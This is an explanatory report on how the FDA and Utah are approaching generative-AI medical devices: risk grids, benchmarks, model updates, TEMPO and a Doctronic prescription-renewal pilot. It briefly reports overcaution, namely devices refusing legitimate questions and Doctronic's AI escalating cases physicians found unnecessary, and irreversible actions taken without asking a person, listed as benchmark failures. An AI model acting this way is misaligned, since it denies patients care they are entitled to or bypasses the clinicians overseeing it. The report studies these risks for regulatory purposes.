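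The user also matters, because patients are less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer, and a generalist may be less able than a specialist. No user can check the results of some measurements and laboratory tests. For tools that tell people whether to seek care, the agency would count both missing people who need care and sending people who don't. Sending everyone to the emergency room wastes resources and frightens people, who may eventually stop trusting the tool.

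Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But independence is only part of probability. The chance that a wrong output affects a patient is

error rate × share of errors that nobody catches

and the independence scale reflects only the second term. Suppose an autonomous system errs once in 1,000 cases and nobody checks its work. One case in 1,000 goes wrong. An advisory tool that errs once in 20 cases, with users catching nine errors out of ten, lets through five in 1,000. The advisory tool would score as less risky while causing five times as many mistakes. Testing would reveal the error rates, so this matters mostly if the FDA uses the grid alone to decide how much testing a product needs.

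UpDoc raises a similar problem. Its app tells patients how to adjust their insulin, which is on the high-harm side of the FDA's examples. Yet the agency cleared the app without a clinical study, probably because its dosing code is fixed, a safeguard that neither scale directly measures.

Covington also notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would want in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

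### Testing devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering evaluating generative devices much as doctors are evaluated, because the range of possible inputs may be too large for ordinary software testing. Doctors are tested on a sample of knowledge and skills, then supervised as they work with patients. Similarly, a sponsor would first run *benchmarks*, standardized tests that involve no patient care, and then confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions. Riskier devices would need more of both. Some academics would go further and license clinical AI as states license clinicians.

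The agency would test the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The symptom checker and the insulin adviser use the same model, but with different instructions, reference material and filters, all of which can change its answers. Excellent results for the symptom checker would therefore be weak evidence about the insulin adviser. The agency would continue to approve each product rather than the underlying model.

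The FDA proposes ten elements for the benchmarks, and each sponsor would use those that suit its device. Innolitics lists them with the details that reviewers might probe:

| Group | Element | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Giving in to trick questions or emotional pressure, or refusing legitimate questions |
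| Safety | Knowing when it is unsure | Answering confidently from outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Missing a dangerous drug interaction |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking enough questions |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Ignoring weight or kidney function in a dose |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Using language the patient cannot follow |
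| Generalizability | Consistency | Changing its answer when the user rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Doing worse with some accents or dialects |
| Agents | Acting in several steps | Taking an irreversible action without asking a person |

Sponsors would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the sponsor and the model developer, and the FDA would apply the same rule to language models used as graders. Innolitics, which has promoted AI judges since 2024, reads this as permission to use them. It suggests that people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and use them to train a judge, which could then take over the grading. That would save a lot of money, but a judge may miss the same errors as the device it grades, especially if their developers trained both on similar data. Human graders would have to check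 its decisions on rare and dangerous cases as well as typical ones.

The FDA also asks whether independent organizations could maintain test sets or run parts of the assessment. If every sponsor used the same test, reviewers could compare scores across products, which is hard when each company writes its own. The agency recognizes that developers may have trained their models on the questions in existing public benchmarks, that many models may already score near the top, and that the cases may not resemble real patients. A private test set would avoid the training problem until its questions leaked, so someone would have to keep writing new ones.

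Lenz thinks the paper mostly gives familiar work new names, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. Lenz also thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a company should write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though pass marks should come from those requirements.

### Confirming the results with patients and clinicians

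Benchmark scores can miss problems that arise in a clinic, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm them, in rising order of rigor:

| Method | What happens | Does the output affect real care? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care | No |
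| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases | Not necessarily |
| Prospective study | The company follows the device's use as it happens, sometimes in a randomized trial | Usually |

The agency says it might not always require a prospective study. That seems right for a triage tool like Aidoc's, but products for patients need more caution. In the randomized trial described earlier, language models did far better alone than when ordinary users consulted them. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment could easily have missed that failure, because neither requires a patient to understand the answer and decide what to do. A study with trained actors might miss it too, since actors have learned the case and may describe it better than a worried patient would. For a symptom checker sold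 to the public, a study with ordinary users would be much more convincing.

Rare events are a reason to keep the benchmarks too. If one conversation in 200 involves an emergency, a shadow deployment would need about 60,000 conversations to include 300 emergencies, while a benchmark can include 300 from the start.

Many medical questions have no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device on these questions with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. A panel that agrees on an answer will usually do better than most individual clinicians, so the median is probably the easier standard, and sponsors will presumably prefer it. The agency also acknowledges that these studies may have too few participants for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how sponsors should choose the sample size.

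### Master files for foundation models

A sponsor that pays to use another company's model may know little about how that company built it. To address this, the FDA suggests a voluntary version of its existing *device master file*, a confidential file that a supplier submits to the agency.

The model developer would send its file directly to the FDA and then authorize particular sponsors to cite it. When the maker of the insulin adviser applied for clearance, it would refer to the file in its submission. Reviewers could read the file, but the developer would not have to show it to the sponsor. According to Hall Render, it could include:

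- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails
- results on health care benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- promises about updates, and whether audit logs are available

The idea has a precedent in drug regulation. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares it to the file a maker of gel capsules might submit to the FDA. The maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to drug companies, but the FDA needs to know them when it reviews a drug that uses the capsule. The consultancy Innolitics reports that when it made its first preliminary inquiry about a foundation model, in 2024, the FDA already suggested master files in its minutes for a model used as a component of someone else's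 device.

A master file would describe the model as a component but would not authorize it for any medical use, because the FDA authorizes finished devices for stated purposes. Each sponsor would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective with its own instructions, filters and users. The file could reduce repetition, however. If 50 sponsors used the same model, reviewers could consult one full description instead of 50 partial ones.

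The capsule comparison also has limits. A chemist who knows what a capsule contains can predict fairly well how it will dissolve, but nobody can predict from a model's architecture how it will answer a question about chest pain. Benchmark results and known failures would therefore probably be the most useful parts of the file, though they would go out of date with each new version. A sponsor that could not see the list of failures would have trouble designing safeguards against them, so the developer would ideally share at least that part of the file with sponsors.

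Developers may not file at all. The FDA itself refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" when it asks what would make the files useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of the market for a general-purpose model, and promises about updates would restrict how the developer runs the rest of its business. A developer might also worry that describing its model's medical abilities in detail would look like evidence that it intended the model for medical use. But Innolitics thinks this openness could help a developer win customers. A sponsor choosing between two equally good models would have reason to pick the one with a file, because reviewers would probably ask the sponsor fewer questions. That incentive will be weak if one model is clearly better than the others.

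### When the developer changes the model

Even a complete master file describes a model at only one point in time. The FDA separates three sources of change: updates by the sponsor, changes that the model undergoes in use, and updates by an outside developer. One of the FDA's 26 questions is how sponsors should detect and evaluate an outside developer's updates.

The simplest protection is *version pinning*. The sponsor's software requests a particular version of the model, and the developer keeps supplying that version after releasing newer ones. Pinning works only as long as the developer cooperates, so Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts for notice of updates, audit rights and service commitments, and to plan for incidents and for the loss of a supplier.

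The notice a sponsor needs depends on how long it takes to get a new version into the device. Suppose a developer releases a version every four months, and a sponsor needs four months to test each one and prepare a submission. FDA review would take another four months, roughly as long as it took for Aidoc's 11-finding device. With an authorized change control plan, the sponsor could skip the review but would still have to test each version.

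| Developer supplies each version for | Sponsor's route | Time in use before withdrawal | Versions the sponsor must adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | New 510(k) | 4 months | Every one |
| 12 months | Change control plan | 8 months | Every second one |
| 24 months | New 510(k) | 16 months | Every fourth one |
| 24 months | Change control plan | 20 months | Every fifth one |

In the first row, the sponsor always has one version in testing and another under review at the FDA. If a single version failed, the device would have nothing to run on for four months. Extending the supply from 12 months to 24 helps the sponsor more than a change control plan does, and requires nothing from the FDA. But the developer would have to keep old models running for a small group of customers, and would presumably charge for it.

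Pinning and notice don't help if a developer changes something without telling its customers. In October 2024, Innolitics published an inquiry to the FDA about whether a company could guard against this by repeating a performance test every night. A nightly test would quickly catch a large change, but it could miss a small change in a rare situation for months because it might include few or no such cases.

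ChatGPT is a recent example of how much a model's medical performance may change between versions, and of how hard the change is to measure. Mount Sinai's test suggests that the January version underrated about half of true emergencies, while OpenAI's own July figures suggest that a later version underrated fewer than one in 100. But the two tests used different cases, so it's impossible to tell from them how much of the difference came from the model. To measure that, a sponsor needs to test both versions on the same cases.

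The FDA's proposed benchmarks would make this possible. The results from before authorization would serve as a baseline, and the sponsor would repeat the tests after each change. Suppose the insulin adviser's sponsor has 1,000 test cases, of which the old model got 950 right and the new one gets 960:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 |

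The new model is one percentage point better, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4. The sponsor can be fairly sure that the update has not seriously reduced average performance. But the new model gets 20 cases wrong that the old one got right, and they might all involve patients who have confused two kinds of insulin. A clinician should read those 20 cases before the update ships. The sponsor can find them only if it has the old model's answers, so it should save them before the developer withdraws that model.

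The FDA has not decided how closely it will review updates to these devices. According to Arnold & Porter, the options under consideration range from a record in the company's own quality system to authorization before the update, with change control plans as one possibility in between. Hall Render notes that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify in advance. A plan could specify benchmark tests instead, but it would still need pass marks for particular kinds of error as well as for the total. Otherwise, the update in the example could go through with all 20 new mistakes.

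### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the company monitors the device more closely after sale. The company might repeat its benchmarks periodically, watch for declining performance, and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could supervise the device, although someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

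Innolitics proposed this trade to an FDA advisory committee in 2024 and argues that it would benefit everyone. A premarket study measures one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch. The company has to pay for the study before it earns anything, and some companies run out of money first. Monitoring covers the version that patients use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Serious manufacturers will monitor their devices anyway, so the FDA might end up with more evidence at a lower cost to sponsors. Innolitics and its clients would benefit from a lighter premarket burden, but it is right that a premarket study is less informative about a product whose model will change within the year.

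The main objection is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of conversations and recognize every serious error they see. For each one they find, about 100 will have occurred. Rarer errors would take longer to find, but the ratio would be the same. With 10,000 conversations a day and a serious error in one of every 1,000, the reviewers would find their first after about ten days. A hundred errors might be tolerable if they were bad answers about poison ivy, but not if they were dangerous insulin doses.

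Reviewers might also see only the conversation. If a patient follows bad advice and ends up in a hospital, the transcript may look fine and the patient may never return to the app. Catching such cases would require hospital records, which the sponsor may not have. The FDA asks how it should divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

The trade therefore makes most sense for devices whose mistakes do limited harm. But the FDA would already demand the least premarket evidence for those devices, so the savings would be smaller than Innolitics hopes.

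Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with it. In earlier guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests, the FDA said that data collected after a device goes on sale might make up for open questions about its effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to act on this. If it did so for generative AI, makers of other devices might reasonably ask for the same treatment. However, the FDA is trying a related exchange in TEMPO, a pilot that lets some companies collect data on digital health devices while patients use them.

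### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and medical technology companies. The sharpest disagreement is over how much responsibility users should bear for a device's errors.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the most detailed industry responses. The Chamber's members include device makers, developers of foundation models and health systems. It likes the idea of a two-scale grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise score similar devices differently. It also worries that if a slightly higher score brought much heavier requirements, companies might design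 their products to stay just below the line instead of reducing the actual risk. It insists that the grid should not become a new classification system, since the law already determines a device's class and its route to market.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies that software has humanlike general ability. It would rather have sponsors test the specific tasks a device performs, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The practical difference may be small, because several of the FDA's ten elements already describe such tasks. But if a device passed a test of general competence, users might trust it with questions nobody had tested, so the Chamber's wording is safer.

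Industry groups had argued against heavy new requirements before the discussion paper appeared. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, said the FDA already had sufficient powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its review pathways. The technology trade group CTA accepted that existing rules would need adapting but warned against restrictions that would block new uses.

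Doctors and hospitals are more worried about being blamed for failures they could not have prevented. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association says it called for risk-based oversight in its response. Its members had already adopted policies in June that demand transparency, audits and physician oversight of AI (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

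The American Hospital Association also sent the FDA recommendations on October 19, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). The association had warned the agency in a letter the previous December that existing rules did not fully account for bias, false outputs and declining performance in AI devices.

The providers' position conflicts with the Chamber's request that the FDA lower a device's risk score if a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. The request is reasonable as a description of risk, but it would also give companies a reason to add a clinician's sign-off and rely on it as a safeguard, even if the clinician had 30 seconds to check a page of fluent text. A fair rule would require the sponsor to measure how often clinicians catch the device's errors before their review can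 lower the score.

Holding "technology companies" responsible also doesn't specify which company. Under current law the sponsor is responsible for the device, but a sponsor that rents its model from another company cannot retrain it and may not learn why it failed. If providers want to hold responsible whoever is best able to evaluate and fix the technology, that may sometimes be the model developer, which currently submits nothing to the FDA.

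Patients have different concerns. Generation Patient wants the government to oversee general chatbots more closely, but the discussion paper does not address them. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, the neuroscientist and autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the FDA never mentions neurodivergent users. The proposed tests across groups cover demographics, dialects, accents and literacy, so a device could pass all of them and still misjudge an autistic patient who answers "Are you in pain?" with a literal "no" because the pain stopped a minute ago.

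## Two FDA pilots: Pre-Cert and TEMPO

In its discussion paper, the FDA only asked whether it should accept less evidence before a generative device goes on sale. It has also tried lighter review in two pilots. The Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, ran from 2017 to 2022. The agency examined software companies and explored whether a company's good record could replace part of the review of each product. Under TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), announced in December 2025, the FDA lets selected companies put unauthorized devices into use while they collect data on how patients fare.

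### Pre-Cert: vetting the company

In the Pre-Cert pilot, the FDA explored whether it could examine how a company writes, tests and maintains code once, and then spend less time on each product. Without such a system, a company with ten software products may have to describe these practices in ten submissions, repeating much of the explanation each time. As the FDA explained in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), it assumed that companies that consistently follow good development practices produce safe and effective software.

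FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a sequence of four steps:

1. In an *excellence appraisal*, the FDA would judge whether the company had a culture of quality and could develop and maintain safe software.
2. The agency would then decide whether a particular product needed any review before sale.
3. If it did, the product would get a *streamlined review*, shorter than usual because the appraisal had already covered the company's general practices.
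4. After release, the company would monitor how the product performed in real use.

The appraisal covered 12 elements, including leadership, risk management, testing and supplier management. FDA staff met engineers, security specialists, clinical staff and customer service teams, and reviewed the numbers each company used to track its work. They collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and *rollbacks* (returns to an earlier version after a bad release). They learned more from these numbers than from the companies' written procedures. Some companies could show only that they followed their procedures, while others could show that they had changed a device in response to the numbers.

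Nine companies took part, including Apple. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

### Testing the idea on real submissions

The FDA began with software it had already reviewed, replacing some of the usual documentation with a summary of the company's appraisal to see whether reviewers could work from it. Reviewers could use either a one-line statement that the company was precertified or a full report they could examine in depth. Medium-length summaries worked worst, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal, because they raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers apparently had to either trust the appraisal completely or go through it themselves, and only trusting it would save much time.

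The agency then tried the approach on new products. Volunteers submitted De Novo requests as usual, and the FDA compared its normal review with a mock version that combined the appraisal with a streamlined review. The FDA decided every request through the normal review, so no product reached the market through Pre-Cert.

Few products were available to test because only nine companies were taking part and the FDA had limited the formal test to De Novo requests. Using De Novo requests also created a legal problem, because a De Novo decision sets special controls for a whole type of device. Controls written for the pilot would also have bound later competitors that never joined it. McCarty (2022), in *FDA’s pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority*, reported that the FDA acknowledged its lack of legal authority had compromised the pilot.

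### Objections and the FDA's verdict

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA about Pre-Cert in October 2018, soon after the agency cleared an electrocardiogram feature for Apple's watch. Warren's office, in *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018), objected that the program would certify the developer "rather than the products themselves". The FDA replied in June 2019, but the senators were not satisfied. That October they sent 18 more questions, MedTech Dive reported, about the appraisals, the use of the De Novo route and the quality of the monitoring data. They also doubted that the agency had the authority to run the pilot.

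The senators made a strong point about monitoring. Participants had to send the FDA performance analytics every quarter, but the agency did not plan to collect the underlying raw data, according to Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*. The FDA could therefore have seen that a company reported few errors without being able to check how the company counted them.

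In its final report, the FDA conceded much of what the senators had argued. It found that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision. The agency could not make companies provide more information than was already required by law, and it had trouble comparing what they volunteered. It concluded that Pre-Cert was not practical under existing law and that a version of it would need an act of Congress.

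Bradley Merrill Thompson, a device lawyer, told RAPS that the FDA had been drawn to something like manufacturing rules for digital health "on steroids". Thompson thought the agency wanted to learn things about a product's quality that testing could not show. The pilot did not establish whether an appraisal can reveal them. It had nine volunteer companies and no comparison group, so the FDA could not tell whether companies that did well in appraisals went on to release safer software.

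Part of the idea may still be useful. The FDA suggested that one appraisal could cover a company's general practices, so reviewers could concentrate on each device's clinical data and security. Each device would still need a review, but it would be shorter.

### TEMPO: use before authorization

TEMPO does not require a new law, because the FDA leaves the existing requirements in place and agrees not to enforce some of them against selected companies. A company writes to the agency, names its device and intended use, and asks the FDA to state which rules it will not enforce. According to the notice that set up the pilot, the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), these rules can include the federal requirements for premarket authorization, investigational devices, and informed consent and ethics review in research.

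The promise applies only within ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026. Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments to organizations that manage a patient's chronic condition, and ties the payments to measurable improvements in health. If a TEMPO company sold the same device for the same purpose outside ACCESS, it would need authorization. Four groups of conditions are eligible:

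- high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, and obesity or overweight with excess abdominal fat
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease, and heart and artery disease caused by plaque
- chronic muscle or joint pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA plans to choose about ten American manufacturers in each group, or roughly 40 in all. Their devices must be finished products for clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not present a potential for serious risk. Each company should also have data that show its device is adequately safe and support a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit. This standard is lower than the reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness required for a De Novo device. In its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA states that it has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for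 these uses.

In return, companies must collect and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA asks each applicant to propose performance goals, a statistical plan, and a date for submitting the device for authorization. It also asks for interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, newly discovered risks, and progress. Companies generally still have to register their devices and run a compliant quality system, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Medicare can also drop an organization whose patients do badly, and it plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were.

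An organization that uses a TEMPO device must obtain "enhanced consent" from patients, telling them that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*.

Some lawyers doubt that TEMPO gives companies much. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) argues that authorization was never the main barrier to digital health, since many products do not need it and many studies of them do not need the FDA's approval. Medicare has traditionally had no way to pay for such products, and ACCESS addresses that problem. The firm thinks one of TEMPO's more significant benefits is that a company could charge for an investigational device.

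### The first four participants

By September 2026 the FDA had named four companies:

| Company and device | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI insights, and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | For monitoring, screening and guidance |
| Cadence HypertensionOS | Proposes starting or changing blood pressure drugs | Adults with Stage 2 hypertension when they start; a clinician decides whether to prescribe |
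| Limbic Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent | Clinicians oversee treatment; excludes patients with several serious conditions |
| SonderMind Adjunctive Care Application | Helps reduce depression and anxiety through a phone app | Adults 22 and older, alongside therapy or medication |

Dexcom's earlier AI feature gave only wellness advice. Helping to screen for diabetes is a medical purpose, so the new program needed either authorization or a place in TEMPO.

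Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists Cadence among the companies using generative AI. But Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) describes the treatment logic in Cadence's HypertensionOS as a fixed protocol with rule-based safety checks. Both accounts could be right if Cadence uses AI elsewhere in the product.

Cadence makes the software, runs the medical practice that uses it, and employs the clinicians who review its proposals. These clinicians make about 24,000 medication changes a year. Having everything in one company should make it easier to report problems quickly, but Innolitics points out that it also makes the independence of the human check an important question. The FDA could ask how often Cadence's clinicians reject or alter a proposal. If they almost never do, either the software is very good or the clinicians are not checking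 it carefully, and an independent audit could show which.

Cadence's earlier research also illustrates a weakness in the data that TEMPO may produce. In a study of 23,638 patients in its program, the share with controlled blood pressure rose from 21.5% to 36.6%. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the program. People often enroll when their high blood pressure or depression is at its worst, and some would have improved anyway. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA has strongly preferred prospective trials for device submissions, so a company could finish the pilot with thousands of patients' records and still lack the evidence it needs.

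### Limbic's voice therapist

Fixed code makes the medical decision in UpDoc's insulin app, while Limbic's language model conducts the therapy itself. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, writes in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026) that Unpacked is apparently the first generative device to do substantial clinical work on the US market with the FDA's explicit knowledge.

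Patients with depression or anxiety talk to the agent in scheduled 20-minute calls, which they can take on a landline. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80. Limbic set up its own medical group, whose clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts as they happen and can take over treatment. The company's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that it submitted more than 100 pages of documentation to join TEMPO (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees*).

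Limbic surrounds a general-purpose language model with other software. One set of programs screens each patient message for danger, sends at-risk patients to a human, and gives the model tightly limited instructions. Another set checks the model's draft reply before the patient hears it.

The company tested this design in a trial of 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry. Each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale for cognitive therapy, without knowing which kind of therapist had led each session. With Limbic's software, the models averaged 4.5, higher than the human therapists, compared with 3.2 alone. This is good evidence that the agent can conduct a competent session, but not that patients recover, because the raters judged only the quality of single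 sessions. The trial also included only volunteers who reported no risk of harming themselves.

The published tests of the safety checks are less reassuring. The program that detects messages about suicide or abuse had an *F1 score* of 0.69. F1 combines the share of dangerous messages that the program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With a score of 0.69, the program could catch anywhere from 53% to 100% of dangerous messages, depending on how many false alarms the company accepts. If it caught 95% of them, only slightly more than half its alarms would be correct. Limbic screens out suicidal patients at the start, but people with depression can become suicidal during treatment. A clinician who reviews the session later might find what the program missed, but possibly too late to help.

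### Similar devices, different rules

TEMPO allows one company to sell a device while a competitor with a nearly identical product must wait for authorization. In *You Better Move Fast*, Newberger (2025) doubts whether the FDA has the statutory authority to treat the two companies differently. When the agency declines to enforce its rules on wellness products, any company that meets the conditions benefits, whereas in TEMPO the agency chooses each company that benefits. American courts generally let agencies decide whom to pursue, which favors the FDA, but a competitor left out of the pilot could still reasonably complain that this is unfair.

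Newberger also finds the pilot hard to reconcile with the FDA's recent stance on blood pressure products. The agency had warned that there was no assurance that uncleared products were safe and effective, yet TEMPO is open to unauthorized devices for high blood pressure. The FDA could answer that a clinician supervises patients in the pilot, whereas someone using a wristband at home may have nobody checking the reading.

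It is also unclear how a device leaves TEMPO. The FDA expects every participant to seek authorization eventually, but the notice sets no limit on how long a device can stay in the pilot and does not explain what happens if the data are poor. By the time poor results appear, Medicare may be paying for the device and patients may depend on it. Stopping Limbic's service, for instance, could interrupt treatment for people with depression.

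### Would either approach suit a general-purpose model?

Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would have relied partly on a company's record to predict how its next product would behave, whereas under TEMPO it relies on clinicians and monitoring to limit the harm if a product goes wrong.

Company-level approval is attractive for products whose models change often, because one appraisal could cover many versions. But the FDA would learn little about a model by appraising a sponsor that rents it from another company. It could instead appraise the model's developer, which makes the changes, but that developer might have an excellent record with office software and no experience with insulin doses. The developer's participation would also probably have to be voluntary, as it was for companies in Pre-Cert.

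A good company can also release a bad update. Suppose an appraisal correctly identifies a developer that gets 98% of its updates right. If the developer releases three updates a year, it has about a 17% chance (1 − 0.98⁹) of releasing at least one bad update within three years. If 50 medical products use the model, the bad update could reach all of them. Each sponsor would still have to test the update in its own product, although company-level approval was supposed to reduce that work.

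TEMPO would catch some problems that an appraisal would miss, because companies have to report what happens to patients. But the FDA accepts only finished devices for particular conditions, so a general-purpose model could not enter on its own. The pilot is too small to show much about the thousands of products that might use such models. If the FDA picked all 40 planned devices at random and none failed seriously, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7.2% of similar devices would fail. Among 2,000 products, about 144 could still fail. The FDA is instead choosing low-risk devices with clinical supervision, so the results will probably look better than they would for a symptom checker that people use alone.

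Model changes also complicate the data. If a developer releases a version every four months and the company adopts each one immediately, a six-month report will combine results from two or three models. Limbic has an unusually good answer, because its trial tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 and found that their scores converged inside its software, although they varied in quality on their own. Giese suggests that such a test could support a change control plan for replacing the model. The test would have to be larger to cover rare dangers, since a trial with 227 sessions would most likely miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions. TEMPO could provide the larger sample if Limbic recorded which model conducted each session and reported each model's results separately.

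## Licensing and checking AI where it is used

Utah made a similar bargain in October 2025, two months before the FDA announced TEMPO. It agreed to waive some of its rules so that Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth practice, could use AI to renew prescriptions. The FDA does not appear to have reviewed the software. Prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate by licensing people, so the pilot raised the question of whether AI should be licensed too.

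### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

A 2024 law lets Utah's AI office suspend particular state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The agreement runs for 12 months from October 24, 2025, and can be extended once, by up to a year. Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

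Utah's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice and not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. It also relaxed several telehealth rules. The state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on an old prescription. The software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy an order for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

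The original list had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Regulators later removed a drug for irregular heartbeats, presumably flecainide, since it was the only such drug on the list.

Physicians check the AI less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
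| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's founders have described the first stage differently, saying it covers the first 250 renewals in each category of medication (Fortune, 2026). With nine categories on the list, that would mean 2,250 reviews. Under the written agreement, 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Even if none of the 250 had a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could be as high as 1.2%.

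The stages are also based on the number of patients rather than the version of the model. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to return to stage one when it changes its AI, so physicians might see a new version's work only in the monthly sample.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew and escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

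Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals, two of which neither physician would support. It would also send about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is generous because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician accepts it, and the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, offers a better comparison by reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians, and they judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about signs of bleeding. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

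Doctronic has also said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a company study that compared treatment plans from 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The study did not cover renewals, and the pilot's first reviewers agreed with the system less often.

About three months in, the state reported no serious safety incidents. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, rates the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

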